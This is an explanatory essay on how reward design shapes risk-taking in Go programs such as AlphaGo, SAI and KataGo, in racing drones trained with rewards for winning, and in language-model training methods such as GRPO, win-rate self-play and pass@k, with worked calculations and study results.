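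A program that compares only chances of winning could also play slack moves when far ahead because they barely change those chances, even if they make a win no safer. With an expected lead of 20 points and a spread of 5, losing a point lowers the chance of winning by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In a level game with the same spread, losing a point lowers it by about 8 percentage points.

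The developers of a program called SAI set out to fix this. They based it on Leela Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaGo's published methods. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI*, had the network estimate the chance of winning with any number x of extra bonus points:

P(win with x extra points) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(α + x))).

Here α is the expected final lead, including komi, and β measures how settled the result is. The curve has nearly the same S shape as Φ(d/s), and a high β corresponds to a small spread. Some of the games used to train it were restarted from lopsided positions, with the komi changed to make them even. When ahead, SAI can then evaluate its moves as if it had to give its opponent extra points, which puts it back on the steep part of the curve. When behind, it can give itself imaginary points in the same way.

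Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, had three strong networks play on a smaller 9-by-9 board against themselves and against weaker networks, with and without this adjustment. The version shown here averages the chance of winning over every bonus between zero and the amount that would make the position even. Each entry gives the share of games won and the average margin in those wins.

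| Opponent and colour played | No adjustment | Adjusted throughout | Adjusted only when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, black | 30.0%, by 11.1 | 11.5%, by 10.7 | 29.3%, by 15.6 |
| Itself, white | 69.2%, by 8.9 | 57.3%, by 13.6 | 60.8%, by 18.8 |
| Weak network, black | 97.2%, by 17.4 | 89.7%, by 27.2 | 96.2%, by 34.7 |
| Weak network, white | 97.2%, by 7.5 | 96.5%, by 16.6 | 95.5%, by 23.5 |

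Against the weak network, playing for points when ahead at least doubled the margin and reduced wins by less than two per hundred games. Most of the points that the unadjusted program gave up there had made its win very little safer, so it probably gave them up because it was indifferent to the margin, rather than to protect its lead. Against an equal opponent, the adjustment reduced white's wins by about eight per hundred games, which suggests that some of the unadjusted program's cautious moves were useful. However, results varied by more than that among the three networks, so the size of this reduction is uncertain.

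In a separate test, two strong amateurs reviewed 40 games without knowing which program had played them. Leela Zero had won its games by an average of 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0, against the same weak network. The amateurs found no wasteful moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's 20 games, compared with 11 of Leela Zero's 20. But Leela Zero won all 200 of the games its sample came from, while SAI won 194 of 200.

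Slack play also makes it harder to measure a program's strength. Okun reported from the 2017 summit where AlphaGo played Ke Jie that the new version could give the version that beat Lee Sedol a three-stone handicap, or three free stones at the start. DeepMind's David Silver cautioned that these stones might not convert directly into human handicaps. Professionals suggested that AlphaGo, if given such a head start, might play slowly and let its opponent catch up.

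### Does a losing program gamble?

AlphaGo's odd moves when behind look like the opposite of its slack moves when ahead. The best-known example of these odd moves is from its fourth game against Lee Sedol. According to Hassabis's match log in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. Lee then played a brilliant move 78, AlphaGo replied with a mistake, and Lee won after 180 moves. Irpan describes surprisingly bad moves that began around move 87, once AlphaGo's estimate of its chances had fallen.

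AlphaGo still rated its position highly when it made its mistake at move 79, so that mistake doesn't fit the explanation that it took risks because it was behind. Müller likewise attributes some of the damage to overconfidence, saying that AlphaGo needed to compromise but continued as if it could get everything.

The later moves are harder to explain. Irpan favoured the theory that AlphaGo was betting that its opponent would make a mistake. AlphaGo's search assumes an opponent that plays like AlphaGo. Playing solidly while behind loses slowly against such an opponent, so a threat that works only if the opponent misses the reply can look like the best chance. A strong human sees the reply at once, and the failed threat leaves AlphaGo worse off. A human in AlphaGo's position would limit the damage and wait for an opportunity elsewhere.

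This kind of gamble makes sense only if it has a better chance than the alternatives. When every move leads to almost certain defeat, the program's estimates may differ by less than their errors, and its choice becomes almost arbitrary. Irpan saw something similar when testing the same kind of search on tic-tac-toe. When the opponent was threatening to complete a line in two places, the program blocked neither and started a line of its own. It had already lost against a competent opponent, so no move was better than any other.

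The SAI experiments help to distinguish useful risk-taking from arbitrary play. When the adjustment was active throughout the game, SAI overestimated its chances when it was behind. Playing black against itself, it won 11.5% of its games with this setting, compared with 29.3% when it used the adjustment only while ahead. The ordinary program's moves when moderately behind were therefore far from arbitrary, and its realistic estimate of its chances won it many games.

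The results changed when the position was nearly hopeless. Morandin and colleagues had their three strong networks play the weak one, which started with two stones already on the small board. Without the adjustment, two of the strong networks won less than 5% of these games. With a half-strength adjustment, they won 12.0% and 22.5%. The third did no better, and a stronger adjustment didn't help any of them further. Overrating its chances may have kept a network playing solidly until its opponent made a mistake.

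The opponent's weakness is probably not the whole explanation. In ordinary games against the same weak network, the full adjustment still reduced black's win rate from 96.2% to 89.7% if it also applied when black was behind. The hopelessness of the position seems to matter too, which would make sense if the program's choices become arbitrary in such positions. A more direct test would replay lost positions many times against a fixed opponent and check whether the program's odd moves produce a wider spread of final scores and more wins than solid moves do.

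Without such a test, a program's style is poor evidence of whether it is ahead or behind. In the fifth game against Lee Sedol, commentators took aggressive moves as a sign that AlphaGo was losing and slack moves as a sign that it was winning. Irpan thought there was some correlation, but a much less clear-cut one than they assumed.

### Adding a small reward for points

In 2018, Morandin and colleagues rejected the obvious remedy of rewarding the program for its winning margin, because it would weaken play. A program rewarded for its average margin could prefer a small chance of a huge win to a near-certain narrow one. Suppose a move wins by 40 points one time in five and otherwise loses by 1.5. Its average margin is 6.8 points, so a program maximising its margin would choose it over a certain win by half a point, and would lose four games in five. A program rewarded for winning would choose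 the certain win, which is safer.

KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, uses a compromise. It maximises the expected value of

u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b),

where x is the final margin and b is the width of the board. The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second adds a limited reward for points, which Wu included to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for playing with handicaps. In KataGo's main training run, c was 0.5 for two days and 0.4 after that. Before each search, the program resets x₀ to the margin it currently expects.

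When c is 0.4, the second term lies between −0.4 and 0.4, so any win is worth more than any loss. Near the expected margin on a full-size board, an extra point is worth as much as two-thirds of a percentage point in the chance of winning. That is enough to discourage the program from wasting points when the result is almost certain, but it matters little in a close game. Because x₀ moves with the expected margin, the reward curve is steepest around the likely result, however far ahead or behind the program is.

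The arctangent also makes long shots less attractive. A one-in-ten chance of 50 extra points averages 5 points, but KataGo assigns it the same utility as a certain 2.3. The function discounts large losses in the same way, so the program won't give up many points to avoid a rare, large drop in its margin unless it could lose the game as a result.

### Allowing for a weaker opponent

The score term doesn't correct the assumption that the opponent is equally strong. In a handicap game, this assumption can make the stronger player's position look hopeless. Suppose white starts 20 points behind with 100 moves each to play. If the opponent is equally strong, white expects to lose by 20 and should look for a gamble. But if the opponent loses an average of 0.3 points per move, white expects to win by 10 from the same position and should be patient.

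Wu gave KataGo some experience of such positions by making 5% of its training games handicap games, but in 90% of those he adjusted the komi to make up for the handicap. Later versions address the difference in strength directly, with a setting called playout doubling advantage. In some training games, one side searches more than the other, and the network receives the size of this advantage as an input. In a real game, a user can then make KataGo play as though it searches several times as much as its opponent. Since 2024, KataGo has also offered a network that predicts the moves of human players of a chosen rank, so the search can consider replies that such a player might make.

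Chess engines have a related setting called contempt, which affects how they treat draws. Leela Chess Zero estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, and its contempt setting shifts these estimates according to an assumed difference in rating. Suppose that against a weaker player, a quiet line gives 5% wins, 90% draws and 5% losses, for an average of 0.5 points, while a complicated line gives 45% wins, 40% draws and 15% losses, for an average of 0.65 points. The engine should choose the complicated line even when the game is level. Its results will vary more, but this is not risk-seeking, because it chooses the line for its higher average.

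## What racing drones learn when the reward is winning

In drone racing, small four-rotor aircraft fly laps through a series of square gates. Flying faster usually leaves less room for error, and a drone that takes a risk and fails can hit a gate. Crashes are easy to count, which makes racing a good physical test of how rewards affect risk. Researchers have trained racing drones with rewards for speed alone, for beating a rival, and for a mixture of the two.

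### Drones trained for speed

Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level human pilots, learned to race without any rival. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained it in simulation (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). It earned rewards for progress towards the next gate, smooth control and keeping the gate in view of the camera. A crash subtracted 5 points and ended the run.

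Swift raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre track and won 15 of 25 races. It lost four by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate, and only two by being slower. Its laps were faster on average than the humans' and their times varied less, so its main risk was failing to finish.

The human pilots decided lap by lap whether to push for speed, and could slow down when they had a clear lead. Swift couldn't detect its opponent and always flew to minimize its expected time. Kaufmann and colleagues noted that it might therefore take too much risk when ahead and too little when behind. The rule for a win-or-lose reward likewise implies that a racer should take less risk when ahead and more when behind.

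Developers can adjust a drone's risk by choosing which network it flies with, even if the drone can't adjust it. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) trained several networks for a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, and report in *MonoRace* that the faster ones were less robust. Their most reliable network took about 23 seconds to fly two laps and succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights, while their fastest took 16.56 seconds. One event gave each team 15 minutes and counted only its best time, so a failed attempt did little harm as long as the drone could fly again. That rule favours a fast, fragile network, even though the team had not trained any of its networks to beat a rival. The team won that event and also used its two fastest networks to win a knockout tournament against human pilots, although neither drone recorded a finishing time in the final.

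In January 2026, human pilot Minchan Kim won a best-of-nine final 5–4 against a faster AI drone from the team TII Racing, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. Kim often let the drone take an early lead and flew clean, controlled laps, an approach that succeeded when the drone crashed. A slower pilot who always finishes wins every heat in which the faster drone doesn't, so being behind isn't always a reason to take more risk.

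### Rewarding a drone for being ahead

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two simulated drones together, with a reward that depends partly on which one is ahead. Each drone has its own policy and can observe the other's position and speed. A drone earns 10 points for passing a gate in the lead and 5 for passing it behind. It earns another 50 for completing a lap in the lead, and nothing extra for completing one behind. It loses 2 points for a crash that ends its race and 0.1 for lighter contact, and a small penalty discourages violent turns.

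Both test tracks have six gate passages per lap, so a drone that leads for a whole lap earns 110 points and one that trails throughout earns 30. Pasumarti and colleagues describe this as a reward for winning, but it is not strictly winner-take-all, because the trailing drone still earns points at every gate.

Training both drones together probably helped them learn to overtake. In an earlier course project, *Learning to Overtake in Drone Racing via Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Pasumarti (2025) trained a drone against a fixed rival that could already fly well. Policies without memory never learned to overtake, probably because they had spent most of their training behind. The policies in the later study also had no memory, but they learned to overtake. If both drones start out equally clumsy, each will sometimes lead by chance and can learn from it.

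Pasumarti and colleagues compared four training setups:

| Setup | Rival in training? | Main reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, single-agent | No | Progress towards the next gate |
| Sparse, single-agent | No | Gates passed and laps completed |
| Dense, multi-agent | Yes | Progress, plus gaining ground on the rival |
| Sparse, multi-agent | Yes | Gates and laps, with more for leading |

A dense reward gives feedback at every moment, while a sparse one gives it only when certain events occur. The researchers raced policies trained with these rewards against one another in simulation, on two tracks, with and without obstacles. Each pair of policies ran 50 three-lap races. The sparse, multi-agent policy won an average of 91.17% of its races. Without obstacles, it beat the dense, single-agent policy in all 50 races on the easier track and in 42 of 50 on the harder one.

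Much of this success came from skill rather than luck. On the harder track, drones trained alone averaged 4.3 metres per second with the sparse reward and 5.0 with a reward for progress. The drone trained against a rival averaged 5.9 when racing on that track. In real flights, it also crashed less often than the drone trained alone on progress, and its speed was closer to its speed in simulation.

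It was less reliable against unfamiliar opponents. In three real races against the dense, multi-agent drone, which flew badly outside simulation, it crashed every time, twice while clearly ahead. The other drone also crashed each time, so all three races were draws.

### Slowing down after the rival crashes

The drone trained to be ahead changed its flying when its rival was out of the race. On the harder track, it flew as follows:

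| Speed (metres per second) | Rival still racing | Rival crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Average | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| At the final gate | 8.3 | 5.4 |

Pasumarti and colleagues call the slower flight risk-averse. Once the rival has crashed, the drone earns the full reward for every gate and lap as long as it keeps flying. In *Mastering the Art of the Game*, published by the supercomputing centre NCSA, Loquercio said the drones had learned to "modulate risk".

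The drone flew more slowly and took a safer path when its rival had crashed than when its rival was racing. This is good evidence that a reward for being ahead can teach an agent to take less risk once it is sure to win. The comparison doesn't show that the drone gambles when it is behind. Pasumarti and colleagues also didn't report how often the drone crashed at each speed, so we can only infer the reduction in risk from its speed and path.

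### How much crash risk is worth taking

The published reward makes it possible to estimate how large a risk of crashing would be worth taking to get ahead. Suppose a drone is just behind its rival as they approach a gate. If it stays behind, it earns 5 points for the gate and can expect to earn V points in the rest of the race. If it tries to overtake, it crashes with probability p, which costs 2 points and everything it would have earned later. Otherwise it passes the gate first and earns an extra G points. Overtaking is worthwhile if

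(1 − p)(5 + G + V) − 2p > 5 + V,

which means that p must be less than G/(G + V + 7).

At an ordinary gate, G is 5. At the last gate of a lap it is 55, because the leader also earns the lap bonus. We can estimate V by assuming that each drone is equally likely to be leading at any point after this gate. Each later gate is then worth 7.5 points on average, and each later lap bonus is worth 25.

Training algorithms usually discount rewards, giving them less weight the later they arrive. Pasumarti and colleagues don't state their discount, but Pasumarti's course project multiplied rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay, with 50 steps per second. At that rate, a reward one second away counts for 61% of its value, and a reward one lap (five seconds) away counts for only 8%.

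The table gives the highest crash risk worth taking in a three-lap race under these assumptions:

| Where the drone tries to overtake | Ignoring later rewards | Counting them in full | Discounting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gate of the race | 42% | 2% | 17% |
| Last gate of the first lap | 89% | 27% | 70% |
| Last gate of the race | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The same reward can justify very different risks at different points in a race. Early on, a drone has a lot to lose by crashing and gains only 5 points by passing one gate first. At the last gate, it has little left to lose. The 2-point crash penalty hardly matters there, since removing it would raise the acceptable risk of crashing only from 89% to 92%. The main deterrent to crashing is the loss of later rewards, and a heavy discount on those rewards weakens it.

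The result also depends on how long a lead lasts. If whoever leads after the first lap stays ahead for the rest of the race, the acceptable risk at the end of that lap rises from 27% to 76%, even with later rewards counted in full.

These figures are upper limits on the risk worth taking. They don't predict how often a drone will crash, because a skilled drone can often overtake with much less danger. The calculation does explain why the drone slows down after its rival crashes. It no longer has to take any risk to stay ahead, and its main remaining reason to hurry is that discounting makes earlier rewards worth more.

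### A policy that stays careful when behind

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced up to four drones at once. Their human opponent was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion who had also raced Swift. The table shows the average share of the race that each completed before crashing. The numbers in brackets are counts of individual flights, so each three-drone race contributes three flights by the policy.

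| Race | Trained policy | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100% (13) | 100% (10) |
| One drone against Schaepper | 100% (5) | 53.33% (5) |
| Three drones against Schaepper | 91.67% (12) | 58.33% (4) |

Schaepper usually trailed and became more aggressive as he tried to catch up. He told the researchers that falling behind early often forces human pilots to take riskier paths. He also said that tightly packed drones made overtaking harder to plan, so competitive pressure may not explain all his crashes.

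Schaepper's gambles may still have been sensible if he cared only about winning, because a pilot who expects to lose by flying safely gives up little by crashing. The policy completed every one-on-one race, so waiting for it to crash, as Kim did against TII Racing, would not have worked. Its best finishing time in those races was also faster, at 16.28 seconds to Schaepper's 17.09.

Geles and colleagues report that their policy kept consistent safety margins whether it was leading or trailing. It was usually ahead of Schaepper, so those races provide little evidence of how it flies when behind. The races without a human provide more, because some of the drones had to trail. In three races between two drones and three races between three drones, every drone finished, including the nine that didn't win.

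### How varied opponents reduced collisions

The policy learned through league training. In three-quarters of its training rounds, it raced earlier versions of itself, with recent versions appearing more often. In the rest, it raced opponents from a fixed pool of 20. Four of these had trained alone for speed and ignored other drones. The other 16 came from various stages of a run in which four separate policies trained together.

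Geles and colleagues tested how this variety affected collisions by racing each kind of policy against copies of itself. Policies that had trained together avoided their original partners almost perfectly because they had settled on compatible racing lines, but against copies of themselves they completed only about 60% of the race on average. League-trained policies completed about 90% of the race with four drones on the track and 56% with eight, twice as many drones as in training.

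Averaged over fields of one to eight drones, the crash rate was 23.3% with league training and 78.0% for policies trained alone. League-trained drones crashed less mainly because they were better at avoiding other drones, since gates and walls caused relatively few crashes. These results may also explain why the drone trained by Pasumarti and colleagues crashed against an unfamiliar rival, since it too had learned alongside a single partner.

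### The fastest policies won most often and crashed most often

Geles and colleagues also simulated 64,000 four-drone races between policies from five training methods. Policies trained alone for speed had the fastest average lap, at 4.93 seconds, compared with 4.96 for league training. They won the most races but failed to finish most of those they entered. League-trained policies completed more of the race than any others and rarely came last.

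Geles and colleagues acknowledge that if only first place matters, the faster policies' extra wins may outweigh their crashes. A developer who kept the policy with the most first places would therefore choose one that crashes often, even though it had never trained against a rival. The earlier example of a developer who keeps only the top scorer shows the same selection effect.

Like the gambles in the earlier examples, reckless speed wins most easily when the other competitors are careful. When four copies of a speed-trained policy raced one another, they all took the same racing line, and the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85%.

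### Why the two studies found different behaviour

Pasumarti and colleagues found that a drone's risk-taking depended on its rival, while Geles and colleagues found that drones were consistently cautious. The most likely reason is that the two groups' rewards for being ahead differ greatly. Geles and colleagues give 1 point for each metre of progress, or about 225 for a full race. They also give 0.01 points per step for first place, falling evenly to 0.0025 for fourth, so leading a 16-second race from start to finish earns only about 6 points more than staying last. Under the reward Pasumarti and colleagues used, leading throughout a three-lap race earns 330 points and trailing throughout earns 90.

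The crash-risk calculation gives a very different answer for the Geles reward. The discount is 0.985 per step, again at 50 steps per second. At racing speed, the progress a drone can still expect to make is worth about 19 points after discounting. Moving from last place to first and staying there is worth about half a point, so even that improvement would justify a crash risk of only about 2%. A drone that slowed down once safely ahead would also lose progress points, so this reward gives it little reason to change its speed based on its position.

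The Geles reward also penalises flying too close to another drone. The penalty starts at 20 centimetres and rises steeply. Just before contact, at 20 metres per second, it subtracts about 1.2 points per step, or 120 times the reward for being in first place. When the researchers strengthened the part of the penalty that depends on speed, drones flew more slowly and completed more of the race. The penalty directly trained the drones to keep their distance, although Geles and colleagues say that the drones learned safe behaviour without explicit safety constraints.

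The penalty is probably only part of the explanation. The policies that learned together probably had the same penalty, yet they still crashed into unfamiliar opponents. League training exposed drones to rivals that would not move out of the way, so the drones had to learn to avoid them.

Adding rivals makes gambling more attractive when only first place counts, but the Geles reward gives the same amount for each place gained, including first. Under that reward, more drones on the track mainly mean more chances to collide, which favours caution.

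The studies also measured different things. Pasumarti and colleagues compared how a drone flew against a live rival with how it flew after the rival crashed, while Geles and colleagues compared leading with trailing during a live race. A drone could keep the same margins whether it was ahead or behind, and still slow down after its rival crashed.

### The comparison that is still missing

Neither study trained the same agent under both winner-take-all and graded scoring. Pasumarti and colleagues' four setups differ in whether a rival is present, how often rewards arrive, or both. Geles and colleagues considered how winner-take-all scoring would rank their finished policies, but didn't train any under it.

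In the closest study, *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1*, Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simulated races to decide how much fuel and battery energy to use on each lap and when to change tyres. They rejected a reward based only on winning because it made training unstable, gave feedback too rarely, and led agents to focus on interfering with one another. They instead rewarded each agent on every lap according to its time gap to its rival, and added a bonus for winning that was roughly as large as the lap rewards combined. They don't report measurements of how the agents raced under the rejected reward, so the paper doesn't show whether it also made them gamble.

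Interference is a separate problem from gambling, because an agent can win by slowing its rival instead of improving its own result. In one real drone race that Pasumarti and colleagues describe, the leader flew wide into a gate and forced its rival into the frame.

A direct test would train identical drones against the same pool of opponents, rewarding one group only for first place and the other in equal steps for each finishing place. Researchers would then freeze the policies, start the drones many times from the same positions ahead of, level with and behind their opponents, and record finishing times, crashes and collisions with rivals separately. If the winner-take-all group crashed more often only when behind, that would suggest its risk-taking depends on its position in the race. If it crashed into rivals more often from every position, interference would be a more likely explanation.

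## Which language-model training methods reward variance

The drone experiments didn't isolate the effect of a reward for winning, but the published training formulas for language models make that effect clearer. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to make it produce answers that earn a high reward, such as correct solutions to maths problems. The model usually writes several answers to each prompt, and the training algorithm compares them. Despite this tournament-like comparison, the most common methods come close to maximising the average reward. Variance becomes an advantage when the reward depends on beating an opponent or on the best of several attempts.

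### Comparing answers with their group average

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a popular method for training models to reason. The model writes a group of answers to a prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

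The subtraction doesn't change the goal. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and R(y) the reward for it. To raise the expected reward, the algorithm averages R(y) × ∇log π(y) over the sampled answers, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Subtracting a constant b from every reward changes this result, on average, by −b × E[∇log π(y)]. The expectation E[∇log π(y)] equals the gradient of the total probability of all answers. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

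The group average isn't quite a constant, because it includes the answer's own reward. But

Rᵢ − (group average) = ((G − 1)/G) × (Rᵢ − average of the other answers),

and the other answers' average doesn't depend on answer i. With eight answers, the expected update is therefore seven-eighths of the ordinary one, in the same direction. The reason for subtracting is to reduce noise. As *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes, the basic method, REINFORCE, can produce very noisy estimates of the gradient. This is variance in the training signal, which has nothing to do with whether the model's answers vary in quality.

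Suppose one approach to a task always earns a reward of 0.6, while another earns 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise. If the group average is 0.5, the safe approach has an advantage of 0.1 every time. The gamble's advantage is 0.5 three times in ten and −0.5 the rest of the time, which averages −0.2. Training moves the model towards the safe approach, as it would if rewards weren't compared with the group average.

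GRPO's original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this does change the goal. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out the effect for answers that are simply right or wrong. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation of its reward is √(p(1 − p)). For large groups, the expected update approaches

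∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2 arcsin(√p)].

GRPO thus approximately maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over prompts, rather than the average of p. For a single prompt the two goals are equivalent, because both increase with p. Over many prompts, GRPO puts extra weight on those that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer this objective to the average of p.

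Neither goal rewards gambling on a single right-or-wrong prompt. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so the model can't change it without changing its average reward. When rewards have more than two levels, dividing by the standard deviation can even discourage gambling on rare, large rewards. If seven answers in a group of eight earn 0, the eighth has an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, whether it earned 1 or 100.

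### When the reward is a win rate

A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. Let F(x) be the chance that the opponent's answer scores less than x. Ignoring ties, an answer that scores x wins with probability F(x). *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that a model's win rate against a fixed reference model depends on its scores only through a transformation of this kind. F acts as the reward curve, and its shape depends on the opponent's scores. If those scores are normally distributed, F gets steeper up to their average and flatter above it. More variable scores therefore help a model that is weaker than its opponent and hurt a stronger one, as the Φ(d/s) rule predicts.

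A win rate also counts a disastrous answer as no worse than a narrow loss. Suppose a model can write a safe answer that always scores 0.6, or a risky one that scores 0.7 six times in ten and 0 otherwise. The risky answer averages only 0.42, but it beats the safe one 60% of the time. If the opponent also switches to risky answers, going back to the safe one wins only 40% of the time. Two copies of a model trained against each other would therefore settle on the risky answer. A model might face this choice when a precise claim impresses the judge if it is right and ruins the answer if it is wrong.

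Many models learn from comparisons without facing this incentive. In standard training from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, and a second model learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. The language model then maximises its average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. A disastrous answer lowers that average in proportion to how badly it scores. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes this method as maximising the log-odds of winning rather than the probability of winning, assuming that the scores predict people's choices correctly.

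Self-play preference training uses the probability of winning directly. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the idea to image models, defines a game in which one policy is trained to raise its chance of winning and the other is trained to lower that chance, with a penalty on each for drifting. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing alone.

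In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), three rounds of self-play training raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, against OpenAI's GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. The win rate of Mistral 7B, a weaker model, rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. Both models started well below 50%, where more variable answer quality can raise the win rate. Better answers would also raise it, and the win rate alone can't distinguish between the two causes.

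The best-documented failures of this kind of training look more like repetitiveness than risk-taking. *S-SPPO* (2026) found that self-play training goes wrong when the judge confidently picks a winner between two answers that mean the same thing, because the model then learns from noise. It adds that alignment training often makes models repetitive. But repetitive answers can still differ in quality, so repetitiveness doesn't rule out risk-taking.

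Some agents learn in contests with more than one rival. *RLRF* (2025) trained small language models to compete for first place in a search ranking, where an agent playing at random would win 20% of the time. The trained agents won more often than that in every setting. Their win rates don't show whether they also came last more often.

### Tournaments among a model's own answers

Tasks such as planning a trip or writing a research report have no answer key, so developers often use another language model as the judge. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that when a judge scores answers one at a time, the scores bunch together as the model improves, for instance between 0.8 and 0.9. The judge's random errors are then about as large as the real differences between answers. To address this, *ArenaRL* makes the answers in a group compete with each other.

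Whether variance raises the average reward depends on the format of the competition. In a round-robin, each answer is compared with every other, and its reward is the share it beats, so reward rises linearly with rank. An approach that always produces a middle-ranked answer therefore gets the same average reward as one that produces the group's best answer half the time and its worst answer otherwise.

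A knockout is different. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, had a model write eight answers to each prompt. In one of their formats, the answers meet in pairs, and each winner earns a point and advances until only one is left. Suppose the judge always picks the better answer, and take an answer that is better than a fraction F of what the model writes. It wins its first match with probability F. To win two, it must be the best of four, which has probability F³, and to win all three it must be the best of eight, with probability F⁷. Its expected number of points is

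F + F³ + F⁷.

In the knockout, a median answer (F = 0.5) earns 0.63 points on average, while an erratic approach that produces the best answer half the time and the worst otherwise earns 1.5. In a round-robin, the two earn the same average score. Yang and colleagues also tried groups of four in which two answers advance. By the same reasoning, the erratic approach then averages 1 point and the median answer 0.56. This smaller gap fits the earlier finding that contests with a larger share of winners encourage less risk.

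Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, to write research reports. After two passes through the training data, the average scores on a benchmark were:

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.1 |
| Best method with separately scored answers | 50.7 |
| Round-robin win rate | 50.6 |
| Knockouts, ten settings | 46.0 to 55.1 |

Six of the ten knockout settings beat the round-robin. The same model judged both the training and the final test, which may have inflated the scores of every method that learned from its judgments. The scores are averages, so they don't show whether the knockouts made the reports more uneven, as the formula suggests they could.

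Other designs reduce the luck in these competitions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that random draws often pair two good answers early, so they first compare each answer with a reference answer and then pair the strongest with the weakest. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new answer with the best, median and worst so far, then uses the results to estimate the new answer's underlying strength. Both changes make the ranking more accurate, but they don't remove the incentive to be erratic if the reward still rises steeply near the top.

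### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Developers often let a model try a problem many times and keep the best result. The usual measure for right-or-wrong answers is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For graded rewards, max@k is the expected reward of the best of k attempts. The best attempt sets the score for the whole group, so a failed attempt doesn't lower that score as long as another succeeds.

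Take the earlier choice between a sure 0.6 and a 30% chance of 1. The model can also mix the two, gambling on some attempts and playing safe on others. The table shows the mix that maximises max@k:

| Attempts (k) | max@k, always safe | max@k, always gambling | Best share of gambles | max@k with that mix | Average reward with that mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
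| 2 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 36% | 0.644 | 0.491 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.657 | 62% | 0.735 | 0.414 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.942 | 88% | 0.953 | 0.336 |

Under max@k, which scores the best of k attempts, always gambling scores lower than always playing safe at k = 2 and higher at k = 3. But even at k = 2, a model trained on max@k should gamble on about a third of its attempts, because a safe attempt still earns its reward when a risky one fails. By k = 8, the mix with the highest max@k earns an average reward only slightly more than half that of always playing safe.

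When answers are either right or wrong, the benefit comes from varying the answers. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right, but the first is right for 60% of such prompts and the second for the other 40%. If the model always gives the first answer, pass@1 and pass@2 are both 60%. If it gives the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, pass@1 falls to 52% but pass@2 rises to 76%.

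### Training on pass@k and max@k

The simplest way to train for the best of k is to give every answer in a set of k the reward of the best one. A bad answer then gets full credit whenever the set also contains a good one, which happens more often in larger sets. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) call this problem "hitchhiking" in *RSPO*.

Their method, risk-seeking policy optimization (RSPO), gives credit to individual answers instead. It weights each correct answer by the derivative of the pass@k formula, k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, and each wrong answer by zero. For k = 8, the weight is 3.8 when the model solves a prompt one time in ten, but only 0.06 when it solves it half the time, because it is already almost certain to succeed within eight attempts and raising p further adds little.

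Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, and tested it on five benchmarks. The simple method did worse as k increased. RSPO beat it throughout, and tended to do best when training and testing used the same k. The larger 7B version showed the same pattern.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) avoids hitchhiking in a similar way. Its method, PKPO, scores each answer by how much it raises the best reward in a set of k answers, averaged over every set that includes it. In the paper's toy problem, a program aims at a point on a line, and each shot lands slightly off target. The reward grows as the shot approaches 1 but drops to zero beyond it. As k increases, the best aim moves closer to 1, so more shots land beyond it.

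In the main experiments, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The table compares ordinary training (k = 1) with training for the best of eight answers (k = 8). MATH is a set of competition problems, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, of which the experiments used an easy subset.

| Model and test | pass@1, k = 1 | pass@1, k = 8 | pass@16, k = 1 | pass@16, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
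| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma2-9B, coding | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B, coding | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma2-9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
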